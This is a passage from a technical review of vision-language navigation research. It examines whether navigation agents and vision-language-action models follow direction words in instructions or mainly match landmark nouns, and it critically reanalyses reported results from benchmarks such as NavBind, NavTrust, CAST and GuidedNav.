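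The gain from shuffling is more credible because *Airbert* found a similar gain of 2.72 points. But the shuffled version is no better than the published VLN-BERT, which scores 59.26%, and the version with both methods is only 1.36 points better than the published model.

The choice of when to stop training adds another uncertainty. Majumdar and colleagues stopped fine-tuning according to success on the unseen validation split, which these tests also use. If Hahn and colleagues did the same, their unseen scores are somewhat optimistic. Selecting for success alone could also discard a model that had learned to use turn words but reached slightly fewer goals.

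One of the figures for the version with both methods is probably wrong. Masking nouns and masking verbs both give a success rate of 43.34%, although masking verbs lowered the success rate of the other versions by less than one point. The verb figure seems most likely to be a copying error. If the noun figure were wrong instead, the main evidence for greater dependence on nouns would disappear, but the loss from masking objects would still have grown from 5.50 to 8.26 points.

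In their conclusion, Hahn and colleagues also claim more for the generated data than the results support. They write that performance improved when they increased the number of routes to about 11,000, and they infer that the model fails because the training environments are too few and too similar. But only the score in seen buildings improved, by about 14 of 1,020 episodes. The new routes also came from the same 61 buildings, so the experiment could not test the effect of more varied buildings. Hahn and colleagues suggest generating instructions for HM3D, a newer collection of 1,000 buildings, which would be a better test of that idea.

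Their three-page conference abstract omits the retraining experiments altogether. In it, Hahn and colleagues present only the masking and swap tests.

### The same methods on a step-by-step agent

Hahn and colleagues also tried the spatial language loss and the generated instructions on Recurrent VLN-BERT. They left out shuffling, which they think applies only to agents that rank whole routes. The generated instructions raised success by about 1.5%, and the spatial language loss changed it by less than 0.1%.

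Hahn and colleagues suspect that the agent had little to gain because it already used all kinds of words. That is reasonable, but the agent's original training data also included many machine-generated instructions, so another 6,000 may not have added much. The 1.5% gain is about as large as the loss that the same data caused for VLN-BERT, and both could be chance. They give no masking or swap results for these retrained agents, so we don't know whether either method changed the agents' use of turn words.

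### What a better test would need

Separating the effects of the two methods would require four versions of VLN-BERT: the standard one, two with one method each, and one with both. Hahn and colleagues report no version with only the spatial language loss. Each version would need several training runs, and performance in buildings excluded from the final test should determine when training stops.

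Stage 4 should use the generated instructions again, this time requiring the model to choose routes by following them. They would also make a good test set, because the rules that generate them work in unseen buildings. A ranker that only matches objects should do little better with these instructions than with none, so a clearly higher score would show that a ranker uses turns or distances.

For human instructions, the candidate list should include pairs of routes that pass the same kinds of objects in the same order but differ in one turn. A ranker that only matches nouns would pick the correct route from such a pair about half the time. The wrong route in each pair could also serve as a hard negative during training.

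## Testing current agents with two instructions at the same fork

Hiding or swapping words shows whether an agent's behaviour depends on them, but not whether the agent does what the new words describe. Newer tests try to distinguish following an instruction from merely reacting to its words. Many examine vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision-language models further trained to output robot actions. A navigation VLA typically receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs small forward steps and turns like those in R2R-CE and RxR-CE.

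### Sensitivity, stability and correct response

Suppose an agent at a piano can go left or right, and it turns left when the instruction says "turn left at the piano". Rewording the instruction can then test three properties.

| Property | New wording | Result that shows the property |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | "Turn right at the piano" | The agent does anything other than turn left |
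| Stability under rephrasing | "When you get to the piano, go left" | The agent still turns left |
| Correct response | "Turn right at the piano" | The agent turns right |

An agent that ignores its instructions is perfectly stable, and one that moves at random looks highly sensitive, so neither stability nor sensitivity shows understanding. Even a correct response to a single instruction proves little, since an agent that always turns right will pass whenever the instruction is to turn right. A proper test therefore gives the agent two instructions at the same fork and requires a different route for each.

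*Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, uses this design. It tests each decision twice from identical starting conditions, for example once with a request to turn left and once with a request to continue straight. To test whether decisions stay stable, it also rewords the requests without changing their meaning.

### Rewording an instruction

*NavTrust* tested the stability of three agents, NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav, in continuous environments. A language model rewrote each instruction in four styles, while other tests put key words in capitals or masked words. The table shows how much success changed on the English part of RxR.

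| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |
| Half of the chosen words masked | −12 | −21 | −28 |

These are most likely percentage points, because ETPNav kept only about 48% of its normal success on average across the instruction tests. ETPNav therefore lost more than half of its successes when the instructions were rewritten formally. Masking all the chosen words left all three agents navigating almost at random. That would be surprising if the masked words were all non-essential, as *NavTrust* says, but elsewhere it describes the masking as random.

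*NavTrust* suggests that ETPNav's small text encoder may have learned only the narrow style of R2R and RxR. Another of its experiments supports this. When a fine-tuned language model first restated the instructions in the datasets' usual style, the average share of success that each agent kept rose by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. The rewrites given to the language model must still have contained much of the necessary information. However, *NavTrust* describes no check that they preserved every turn and landmark, so some of the losses may come from vaguer directions.

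The language of an instruction can affect success even more than its style. Uni-NaVid, which was trained mostly on English, succeeded in 55% to 59% of English episodes but only 11% to 12% of those in Hindi or Telugu. ETPNav, which was trained on all three languages, succeeded in 54% to 60% of episodes across them.

In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) tested rewording on a physical robot in a mock studio apartment. Five participants each arranged the furniture and described a route with two landmarks. The robot scored 50% for reaching only the first landmark and 100% for reaching both. It scored 100% over three runs with an instruction to go past a lamp and some plants to a bookshelf, but 33% with a reworded version in the same room.

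The robot did better when the instruction named a new final goal than when it described the same goal in other words. The comparison used only five original instructions, but it suggests that an agent can respond correctly to new content and still behave inconsistently when only the wording changes.

Anwar and colleagues found the opposite weakness in a simulated robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. When they changed "right" to "left" in an instruction to push a block, the arm still pushed it right.

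### Putting wrong words into an instruction

In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) altered R2R-CE instructions to include the kinds of mistakes people make. They replaced a direction word with its opposite, an object with another that often occurs in the same room, or a room with another type of room that is often next to it. They then gave the correct and faulty versions to BEVBert, the leading agent on that benchmark at the time.

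A wrong direction lowered BEVBert's success by 18.64% in relative terms, compared with 8.47% for a wrong object and 6.66% for a wrong room. All three errors together lowered it by 30.64%. Each single-error test changes one word, so the number of altered words can't explain the difference between them, though it could explain the difference Hahn and colleagues found when they masked all nouns. But the errors are not equally severe. An agent that looks for a sofa instead of a chair may still end up in the right room, or within 3 metres of the goal.

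Because the faulty instructions have no reference routes, the losses show that BEVBert is sensitive to these words, but not that it follows them.

Taioli and colleagues also trained a detector to decide, from the instruction and the agent's images, whether the instruction contained an error. It scored 0.80 for room errors, 0.74 for object errors and only 0.58 for direction errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direction errors may be harder to detect partly because an agent that obeys a false "left" produces a path that agrees with the instruction.

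A test can define a correct response to a false instruction. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a valid instruction with a false one that has the same starting point but names an object missing from the target room. Given the false instruction, the agent should search that room and report that it can't find the object.

### Left and right from the same starting view

*Navigating the Nuances* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of instructions in which both describe a real route. Wang's team chose junctions where the paths lead in clearly different directions and wrote short commands such as "turn left, then walk straight". There are 192 commands for turning left and 192 for turning right, with pairs that share a starting view, and 195 for turning around. For some of the agents tested, the table compares results on all 579 commands with ordinary R2R success.

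| Agent | Correct direction (%) | R2R success, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.79 | 15.88 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | 72.02 | 62.75 |
| HAMT | 79.62 | 63.22 |
| BEVBert | 63.21 | 75.18 |
| ScaleVLN | 72.88 | 80.97 |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 vision | 92.68 | 41.30 |
| People | 95.83 | |

BEVBert's success rate on R2R is 12 points higher than HAMT's, but its score for directions is 16 points lower. NavGPT, which relies on a general language model without navigation training, scores close to people on directions but far below the trained agents on complete routes. Success on R2R therefore poorly predicts whether an agent can carry out a simple turn.

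The score for directions counts each command separately, so an agent that always turned left would still follow one command correctly in every left-right pair. Wang's team found that the agents trained on navigation data strongly favored some directions over others. The commands are also much easier to interpret than ordinary instructions because they come at the start of an episode, so the agent doesn't have to work out which part of the instruction it has already completed.

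### How *NavBind* builds two instructions for one fork

*NavBind* tests agents in the middle of a route. It looks for route forks, points from which an agent can take two or more routes, so that only the instruction can settle which is right. It takes its routes and English instructions from R2R-CE and RxR-CE. Two such instructions might be:

- **Route A:** "Leave the kitchen and walk down the hallway. Turn left at the piano and stop by the second door."
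- **Route B:** "Leave the bedroom and walk down the hallway. Turn right at the piano and stop at the window."

The procedure is as follows:

1. Find two routes in one building that share a stretch of path in the same direction and then part at a fork.
2. Cut each instruction at the fork, using existing annotations that link short pieces of text to parts of the route.
3. Keep the first half of instruction A, and attach the second half of either A or B.
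4. Lead the model along route A to the fork, so that its memory contains the images and actions from that route.
5. Give it one of the two instructions and record its next four actions, then repeat from the same state with the other instruction.

In the example, both instructions begin with "Leave the kitchen and walk down the hallway," which the agent has just done, and differ only in what comes next. The shared beginning ensures that the agent reaches the fork facing the same way on both routes, since "turn left" would otherwise mean different directions.

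The same pair also provides a second test, in which the model arrives by route B. *NavBind* defines a context as a combination of a fork, a history and the completed part of an instruction. It keeps only contexts where the correct actions for the two branches differ within four steps, which leaves 3,252 contexts from 1,648 pairs of routes.

### Measuring the shift towards the instructed route

The simplest measure is how often the model produces the same four actions under both instructions. But its preferences can shift without changing the final choice, so *NavBind* also examines the probabilities behind the actions. It first computes the average loss

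$$L(g \mid s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(z_k \mid I_s, H, z_{<k}),$$

where $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the output tokens that encode the correct actions for branch $g$, $I_s$ is the instruction that describes branch $s$, and $H$ is the fixed history. At every position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens $z_{<k}$. A lower loss means that the model considers the actions more likely.

The likelihood difference compares the same actions under the two instructions:

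$$d_A = L(A \mid B) - L(A \mid A), \qquad d_B = L(B \mid A) - L(B \mid B), \qquad \bar d = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B).$$

A positive $d_A$ means that the actions for branch A are more likely when the instruction describes A. Keeping the actions fixed largely cancels out the agent's general habits, such as a tendency to move forward.

Suppose the tokens for the left turn have a typical probability of 0.30 when the instruction says "right" and 0.69 when it says "left". Then $d_A = \ln(0.69/0.30) \approx 0.83$. StreamVLN, one of the tested models, has a similar mean of 0.836, so its tokens for the instructed actions are about $e^{0.836} \approx 2.3$ times as likely under the matching instruction as under the other one. A four-token sequence is then about 28 times as likely.

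A model can show a positive difference and still not take the instructed route. If "turn left" raises the probability of a left turn from 0.10 to 0.23, the ratio is the same, but the model will usually do something else.

### Four models with similar success

The table shows the results for four navigation VLAs. The success rates are published figures for complete RxR-CE episodes in unseen buildings, and the ratio is $e^{\bar d}$.

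| Model | RxR-CE success (%) | Same actions under both instructions (%) | Mean likelihood difference | Ratio per token | Both branches more likely when instructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 85.79 | 0.0127 | 1.01 | 29.15 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 32.41 | 0.8360 | 2.31 | 80.38 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 30.75 | 0.3643 | 1.44 | 72.88 |
| FutureNav | 54.5 | 25.49 | 0.4411 | 1.55 | 70.60 |

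StreamVLN and FutureNav have nearly equal success rates, but StreamVLN's preferences shift much more strongly towards the instructed branch. Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate, but in 86% of contexts it produces the same four actions whichever branch the instruction describes. It samples its actions randomly, so some of the differences in the other contexts may be noise.

The last column gives the percentage of contexts in which $d_A$ and $d_B$ are both positive. *NavBind* compares it with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that the two differences are independent and that each is positive half the time. This assumption is doubtful because, if a model only chose between left and right, the two differences would always have the same sign, and an arbitrary reaction to the wording would make both positive in 50% of contexts. Uni-NaVid's 29.15% is therefore not clear evidence that it follows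 the instruction. The other three models are well above both 25% and 50%.

The result for Uni-NaVid is hard to reconcile with *NavTrust*, where it lost 24 to 36 points when instructions were reworded. Those losses mean it must use the instruction at some point in an episode. It may respond to the new branch only after the first four actions, or it may depend on the text mainly for other decisions, such as when to stop. Neither study tests these explanations.

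*NavBind* does not report how often each model's generated actions matched the instructed branch, which would be the most direct measure of a correct response. A driving study, *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), includes this measure. It freezes the camera images shortly before an intersection, asks for every legal manoeuvre in turn, and records what the model does without any instruction. Subtracting that baseline from the model's accuracy shows how much of the accuracy comes from the instruction.

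### When the actions should stay the same

*NavBind* also includes a stability test for three of the models. The test keeps the fork and the second half of the instruction fixed but changes the agent's route to the fork and the first half of the instruction, which describes that route. The correct next actions stay the same, so the model's actions shouldn't change. The table compares this test with the main one.

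| Model | Actions changed with the new branch (%) | Actions changed with the new history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 67.59 | 48.58 |
| JanusVLN | 69.25 | 74.82 |
| FutureNav | 74.51 | 72.33 |

FutureNav changed its actions almost as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed, and JanusVLN changed its actions more often when they should have stayed the same. Much of their apparent sensitivity to the instruction may therefore be general instability. This would explain why FutureNav changes its actions more often than StreamVLN even though FutureNav's preferences shift less towards the instructed branch.

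Part of the contrast with StreamVLN may arise because it outputs several actions from one image, whereas JanusVLN and FutureNav receive a new image after every action. For those two models, one early difference can change all the later images and actions.

### Types of fork and the role of nouns

*NavBind* breaks down results by fork type only for StreamVLN. The breakdown covers the 2,498 contexts in which the correct routes diverge at the first action.

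| First actions of the two routes | Contexts | Same actions under both instructions (%) | Mean likelihood difference | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or left | 486 | 37.24 | 0.7426 | 2.10 |
| Forward or right | 508 | 33.07 | 0.8404 | 2.32 |
| Left or right | 1,504 | 26.66 | 1.0135 | 2.76 |

StreamVLN distinguishes opposite turns better than it distinguishes a turn from going forward. Yang and colleagues found something similar in the older agent HAMT, which assigned some probability to forward moves whichever turn the instruction specified.

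*NavBind* tests whether the instruction as a whole guides the action, so these results do not show that StreamVLN uses the words "left" and "right". The second halves of two paired instructions usually differ in their landmarks as well as their turn words. In the piano example, one mentions a door and the other a window, so a model that sees the window on the right could choose correctly from the nouns alone. To separate turn words from nouns, *NavBind* would need pairs whose second halves differ only in the turn, or forks where neither set of landmarks is visible yet.

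StreamVLN also responded less when it had already completed a longer part of the instruction. The mean likelihood difference was 0.89 when that part had at most 47 tokens and 0.77 when it had at least 77. Longer instructions usually describe longer journeys and come more often from RxR, so the number of tokens may not be the cause.

StreamVLN also did better with the original pairings of history and instruction. Its loss on the correct actions was 0.134 higher for recombined instructions than for original ones on routes from the training data, and 0.061 higher on routes in unseen buildings. Awkward joins between the two halves could explain a gap on both sets of routes, but not why it is about twice as large on training routes. *NavBind* interprets the larger gap as a sign of overfitting to the original pairings. Similarly, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes how models controlling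 robot arms often fall back on the behaviour they learned for a scene when the instruction asks for a different, equally feasible task.

This matters for the main results because 2,367 of the 3,252 contexts come from training routes and only 385 from unseen buildings, while the published success rates all come from unseen buildings.

*NavBind* also compared the 25% of the image that received the most attention under each instruction. These regions overlapped less for StreamVLN (0.60) than for Uni-NaVid (0.86), where 1 means identical regions. When the correct actions first differed at the second, third or fourth step, StreamVLN's overlap was lowest at that step. This fits the likelihood results, but it doesn't show that the regions were relevant or caused the action.

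The test also covers only four actions. With R2R-CE's standard steps, that is at most one metre of movement or a 60-degree turn, but the distance varies between models because each keeps its own step sizes. A model may still get lost after a correct start or recover from a bad one.

### Deleting words and inserting antonyms

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, measured the sensitivity of four other agents: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. The published success rates on R2R-CE are about 65% for the first three and 54% for NaVILA. Makowski's team placed each agent at a fixed point on the reference route, altered part of its input, and compared the movements it predicted before and after:

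$$\delta = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left[\text{MSE}(a_j, \tilde a_j) + \lambda\,\angle(\phi_j, \tilde\phi_j)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the number of predicted actions, and $a_j$ and $\phi_j$ are the agent's position and heading after action $j$ with the original input. Symbols with a tilde are the same quantities with the altered input. MSE is the mean squared error between the positions, and $\lambda$ puts turns and steps on a common scale. The formula does not include the correct route, so any change in movement raises the score.

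In one test, researchers deleted groups of one, three or five words from the instruction at 100 decision points. They had hand-marked the part of each instruction that mattered for the next decision, such as "go down the stairs and turn right". The table shows how often the most influential words fell inside that part.

| Agent | Most influential word inside the relevant part (%) | Top 15 words inside the relevant part (%) | Cases where no deletion changed the movement (%) |
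|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 50.93 | 37.95 | 32.41 |
| AwareVLN | 41.67 | 36.06 | 48.15 |
| DualVLN | 40.74 | 34.05 | 20.37 |
| NaVILA | 34.26 | 29.45 | 2.78 |

Even for CorrectNav, the most influential word lay outside the relevant part of the instruction about half the time. NaVILA reacted to deletions in nearly every case, but its reactions were the least selective. Its most influential word was hardly more likely to be relevant than the average word in its top 15. Those 15 words make up about half of a typical R2R instruction, so the most influential word was probably not much more likely to be relevant than a word chosen at random.

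In almost half of all cases, AwareVLN's movement stayed the same when words were missing from the instruction. Makowski and colleagues interpret this as robustness, since the agent can infer missing words from the surrounding text. But AwareVLN would also have moved the same way if it had ignored those words.

A second test replaced words with antonyms to make such inferences harder. The replacements started at the beginning of the instruction and gradually covered more of it. If an agent tracks its progress, changes near the beginning of the instruction should affect it early in the route, and only changes to the later text should affect it later in the route.

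CorrectNav and DualVLN roughly showed this pattern. NaVILA was sensitive mainly at the start of the route, so the instruction seems to have influenced its first choice of direction much more than its later movements. AwareVLN became unstable near the end no matter how many words had changed, and Makowski's team could not explain why.

Few nouns have antonyms, so this test probably changed directions and verbs more than landmarks. It shows that these words can affect current agents, but not how their importance compares with that of nouns.

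Makowski and colleagues conclude that the four agents are sensitive to the instruction, the current image and remembered images, and that no single input dominates. This is compatible with the weak and uneven responses in *NavBind*. The two studies share no models and measure different properties. If "turn right" replaces "turn left" and the agent walks straight on, $\delta$ rises, but the agent has not followed the new instruction.

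The sensitivity of an agent's individual movements to blurring did not predict its success either. When Makowski's team blurred 90% of the remembered images during complete episodes, CorrectNav's success rate fell from 56% to 36% and AwareVLN's from 58% to 16%, even though AwareVLN's movements had been less sensitive than CorrectNav's.

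## Training current policies to act on changed instructions

In *NavBind*'s tests, Uni-NaVid took the same four actions in 86% of contexts, whichever branch the instruction described. A policy (a trained model that turns images and an instruction into actions) can behave like this and still fit its training data almost perfectly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the formal reason in *APT*, a study of robot arms. The reason lies in the training data rather than the kind of robot, so it also applies to navigation.

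### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

Let $v$ be what the policy sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the recorded action. Entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is zero when an outcome is certain and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when two outcomes are equally likely.

Training lowers a loss that measures how improbable the policy finds the recorded actions. The lowest possible average loss is $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ for a policy that uses the instruction and $H(a \mid v)$ for one that uses only vision. The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action:

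$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell).$$

This quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the information that the action adds about the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v,a) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, and therefore

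$$H(a \mid v,\ell) \;\le\; H(a \mid v) \;\le\; H(a \mid v,\ell) + \varepsilon.$$

A vision-only policy can thus come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss.

Suppose that 98 of 100 training examples at a certain piano say "turn left", two say "turn right", and the recorded action always obeys. Then

$$H(\ell \mid v) = -0.98\ln 0.98 - 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx 0.098.$$

Because 98% of the training examples call for a left turn, a policy can reach a loss of 0.098 without the instruction, compared with zero when it uses the instruction. If left and right turns were equally common, the loss without the instruction could not fall below 0.693. A policy that always turns left would be correct in only half the cases of a test that asks for each turn equally often.

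The loss also averages over every view in the data. If one view in ten is a fork and the images determine the action everywhere else, the forks add only 0.07 to a vision-only policy's loss, even when the instructions there are evenly split.

The bound shows that a good vision-only solution exists, but not that training will find it. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends towards this solution because it is simpler, which is plausible but unproven. Their assumption also fits robot arms better than navigation. A visible drawer suggests an instruction to open or close it, but in R2R roughly four training routes pass through an average panorama. R2R also has three differently worded instructions for each route, so the images can't determine the exact text. These differences in wording don't change the correct action, though, so the vision-only loss may be close to the best possible even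 where $H(\ell \mid v)$ is large.

Experiments with robot arms provide direct evidence of the shortcut. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested three trained models without instructions on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

| Model | Success with instructions (%) | Success without instructions (%) | Success without instructions, LIBERO-Goal only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
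| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one fixed scene, so a model can tell which task to perform only from the instruction. A model that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is about what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieved.

### When nouns leave little for direction words to add

Xu and colleagues treat the instruction as a whole, but the same steps apply to its parts. If $n$ stands for the nouns and $d$ for the direction words, then

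$$I(a;d \mid v,n) \le H(d \mid v,n).$$

Direction words add little information if the images and nouns together nearly determine them. Suppose that left and right are equally common at a set of forks. At nine forks in ten, the agent can see that only one branch leads to the landmark in the instruction, and at the tenth both branches fit the nouns. Using the nouns then lowers the average loss by $0.9 \times 0.693 \approx 0.62$ nats per fork, and using the direction words as well lowers it by only another 0.07. A policy that read only the nouns would therefore do nearly as well as one that read everything, although a policy that ignored the whole instruction would have a much higher loss.

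This inference is consistent with the difference Hahn and colleagues found between path-ranking agents, which see what lies beyond each turn, and step-by-step agents, which often don't.

It also means that an agent can need the instruction to succeed on the training data without needing its direction words. To make those words necessary, the training examples must include forks where the same nouns fit both branches.

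### CAST: several instructions for the same view

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, change the training data so that one view comes with several instructions, each with its own action. They start with recordings of different robots driving indoors and outdoors, which have no written instructions, and process them as follows:

1. Cut each recording where the robot's heading changes sharply, and label each piece with one of six basic commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
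2. Train a small policy to carry out these commands from camera images while avoiding collisions.
3. Have a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write instructions that describe what the robot did, and filter out those that contradict the basic commands.
4. At the boundaries between pieces, ask Gemini what else the robot could have done from the same view. Each answer consists of a new instruction and a matching basic command. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the alternative might be to turn left towards a door.
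5. Have the small policy generate the actions for each alternative.
6. Fine-tune a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on the original and alternative examples.

The final dataset has about 16,000 recordings with 65,000 instructions for what the robots did, plus 86,000 alternative action sequences. The alternatives are only eight steps long and have no images of what the robot would have seen, so the policy learns from them how to begin a different route but not how to complete it.

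Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on the same information that Xu and colleagues bound from above. If $c$ is the basic command that corresponds to an action, then

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \ge H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid \ell,v).$$

The right-hand side is zero if every view has only one command. It rises to 0.693 if two commands are equally common and the instruction always makes clear which one applies. Glossop and colleagues describe the link to their actual procedure as heuristic.

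The bound doesn't distinguish nouns from direction words. As in *NavBind*, the two instructions in the hallway example differ in their landmarks as well as their turns, and the procedure doesn't require pairs that differ only in the turn.

The labels are also noisy. Eleven people judged 440 of them and accepted about 60% of the descriptions of what the robot did and 70% of the alternatives. Gemini usually named the right objects but often got the robot's movement relative to them wrong. Some alternative action sequences would have led to a collision.

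#### Results on a real robot

Glossop and colleagues tested the trained model on 27 short instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each. The standard VLA is the same model trained without the alternatives. In the planning baseline, a vision-language model picks basic commands during the run and the small policy carries them out. In CoNVOI, a vision-language model chooses a path through numbered points on the image, and a laser scanner is used to avoid obstacles. The last column shows a smaller network trained on the CAST data. The table totals the successes across individual tasks.

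| Type of task | CAST | Standard VLA | Planning | CoNVOI | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | 24/45 | 7/45 | 7/45 | 20/30 | 18/45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27/45 | 2/45 | 8/45 | 6/30 | 8/45 |
| Go to a place described relative to something | 17/45 | 14/45 | 11/45 | 14/45 | 18/45 |
| All | 68/135 | 23/135 | 26/135 | 40/105 | 44/135 |

CAST raised the success rate from 17% to 50%. Glossop and colleagues report a 27% improvement, but the difference between these rates is 33 percentage points. On the 21 tasks that CoNVOI attempted, the CAST model succeeded in 57 of 105 trials and CoNVOI succeeded in 40. Even the smaller network did better with the CAST data than the standard VLA did without it, so much of the gain probably comes from the data.

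The gain is smallest for instructions that describe a place relative to something else. In four pairs of tasks, the instructions differ only in "left" and "right", so these pairs come close to isolating direction words.

| Instruction | CAST, left | CAST, right | Standard VLA, left | Standard VLA, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the left/right of the chair | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| Move to the left/right of the pole | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
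| Move to the left/right of the pillar | 1/5 | 1/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Move along the glass wall on the left/right | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

For the six "left of" and "right of" tasks, CAST succeeded in 13 of 30 trials and the standard VLA in 12. CAST did much better with the chair and the pole, but much worse with the pillar. A policy that always passed the pillar on the same side could not succeed at both tasks from the same starting position, so the standard VLA's ten successes with the pillar mean that either it followed the words or the starting positions differed. Glossop and colleagues don't explain this result, which contradicts their general finding that the standard VLA largely ignores language.

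With five trials per task, these results don't establish that CAST improves the use of direction words. The tasks also require interpreting those words as positions beside an object, which is a different skill from turning left at a landmark in the middle of a long route.

Most of CAST's extra cost comes from preparing the data, which requires many queries to a commercial model. The finished policy runs without Gemini. However, it has trouble with moving obstacles. When a person walked in front of the robot, success on six tasks fell from 63% to about 40%, because the policy often failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the policy's slow reactions or the lack of images from alternative routes.

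They also applied CAST to a robot arm. The standard VLA and the CAST model did about equally well when the scene contained only the relevant objects, succeeding in 32 and 35 of 60 trials. With distracting objects present, the individual results add up to 19 successes for the standard VLA and 32 for CAST. This fits the information bound, since the instruction matters only when the scene allows several tasks.

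### GuidedNav: supervising attention during training

*GuidedNav* (2026) leaves the routes and instructions unchanged but gives the policy more feedback during training. Its example instruction is to walk towards a yellow chair, walk past a dining table and enter a room. "Move forward" can be the correct action at every stage, so the action alone doesn't indicate which part of the instruction the policy should be following.

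The method uses attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each word or image region. *GuidedNav* reads these weights at the position just before the first action and adds two losses:

$$L_{\text{subtask}} = -c\,\log \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i, \qquad L_{\text{landmark}} = -\log \sum_j m_j \beta_j.$$

Here $S$ is the part of the instruction that currently applies, $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention on word token $i$, and $c$ keeps long stages from dominating. In the landmark loss, $\beta_j$ is the share of attention on image region $j$, and $m_j$ is the fraction of that region that the landmark covers. If the share of attention on $S$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the subtask loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22, ignoring $c$.

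A third form of guidance trains the policy's image features to match those of VGGT, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry. Other models create most of the labels for the two attention losses by dividing instructions into stages, matching the stages to camera images and outlining the landmarks. The policy doesn't need VGGT or the labels after training.

The table shows the effect of each form of guidance on R2R-CE in unseen buildings. The base model had the same training without guidance.

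| Training | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 56.1 |
| Subtask attention | 62.9 | 55.2 |
| Landmark attention | 62.6 | 55.8 |
| Spatial guidance | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| All three | 65.4 | 59.1 |

The complete method improved success by 6.1 points, mostly on routes longer than about 8.4 metres. Using either kind of attention guidance alone slightly lowered SPL, so the agent reached more goals but took less efficient paths. On RxR-CE, the complete method reached 64.9% success and an nDTW of 69.2, the highest among the single-camera agents in its comparison. It also ran slightly faster than StreamVLN, so the extra work is mainly in labelling and training.

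All of these tests used the datasets' ordinary instructions. *GuidedNav* doesn't swap or mask direction words or compare different instructions at the same fork, so its results don't show whether the agent would turn the other way if the instruction changed.

Landmark guidance could even strengthen noun matching, because it rewards attention to the objects that an instruction mentions. Subtask guidance also covers direction words, but doesn't require the policy to use them. For the labelled stage "Turn right and go down the long hallway," the loss is equally low whether the attention falls on "right" or on "hallway". A better nDTW doesn't show that the agent uses direction words either, since an agent can follow a route closely by finding its landmarks in order.

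The attention measurements show only that *GuidedNav* attends more accurately to the current part of the instruction and the correct landmark than the base model does. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, *GuidedNav* scored 76.1 for distinguishing the current part of the instruction from the rest, and the base model scored 53.2. The strongest attention fell on the correct landmark 49.1% of the time in *GuidedNav* and 15.2% in the base model. But the base model still reached the goal in 59.3% of episodes with near-chance attention on the first measure, so it must have relied on other parts of the network or on other cues. *GuidedNav* also cautions that its attention maps don't measure how much a word or image region contributes to an action.

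Running *NavBind*'s paired instructions on the base model and each guided version would show whether guidance changes how the model responds to a new route. Comparing the landmark and subtask versions on pairs with identical nouns would test the concern about noun matching.

### APT: learning to move before learning the instructions

Xu and colleagues' method, APT, changes the order of training for VLAs that combine a pretrained vision-language model with a separate network, the action expert, that produces continuous movements. The action expert normally starts with random weights and learns from images and instructions at the same time. Xu and colleagues argue that it then learns the vision-only shortcut, and that its errors damage the pretrained model's language abilities.

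They start from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v,\ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\; L(\ell \mid v,a).$$

The first factor is the probability of an action based on vision alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose vision alone gives a left turn 70% and a right turn 30%, and the instruction is nine times as likely to accompany a right turn as a left turn. The probability of a right turn is then $0.3 \times 9 / (0.3 \times 9 + 0.7) \approx 79\%$.

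APT trains the policy in two stages rather than computing the two factors separately. In stage 1, the action expert learns to predict movements without language, while the vision-language model stays fixed. In stage 2, Xu and colleagues double the number of layers in the action expert, add the instruction and train the whole policy. A learned gate controls how strongly features from the vision-language model enter each layer, which should help preserve what the expert learned in stage 1.

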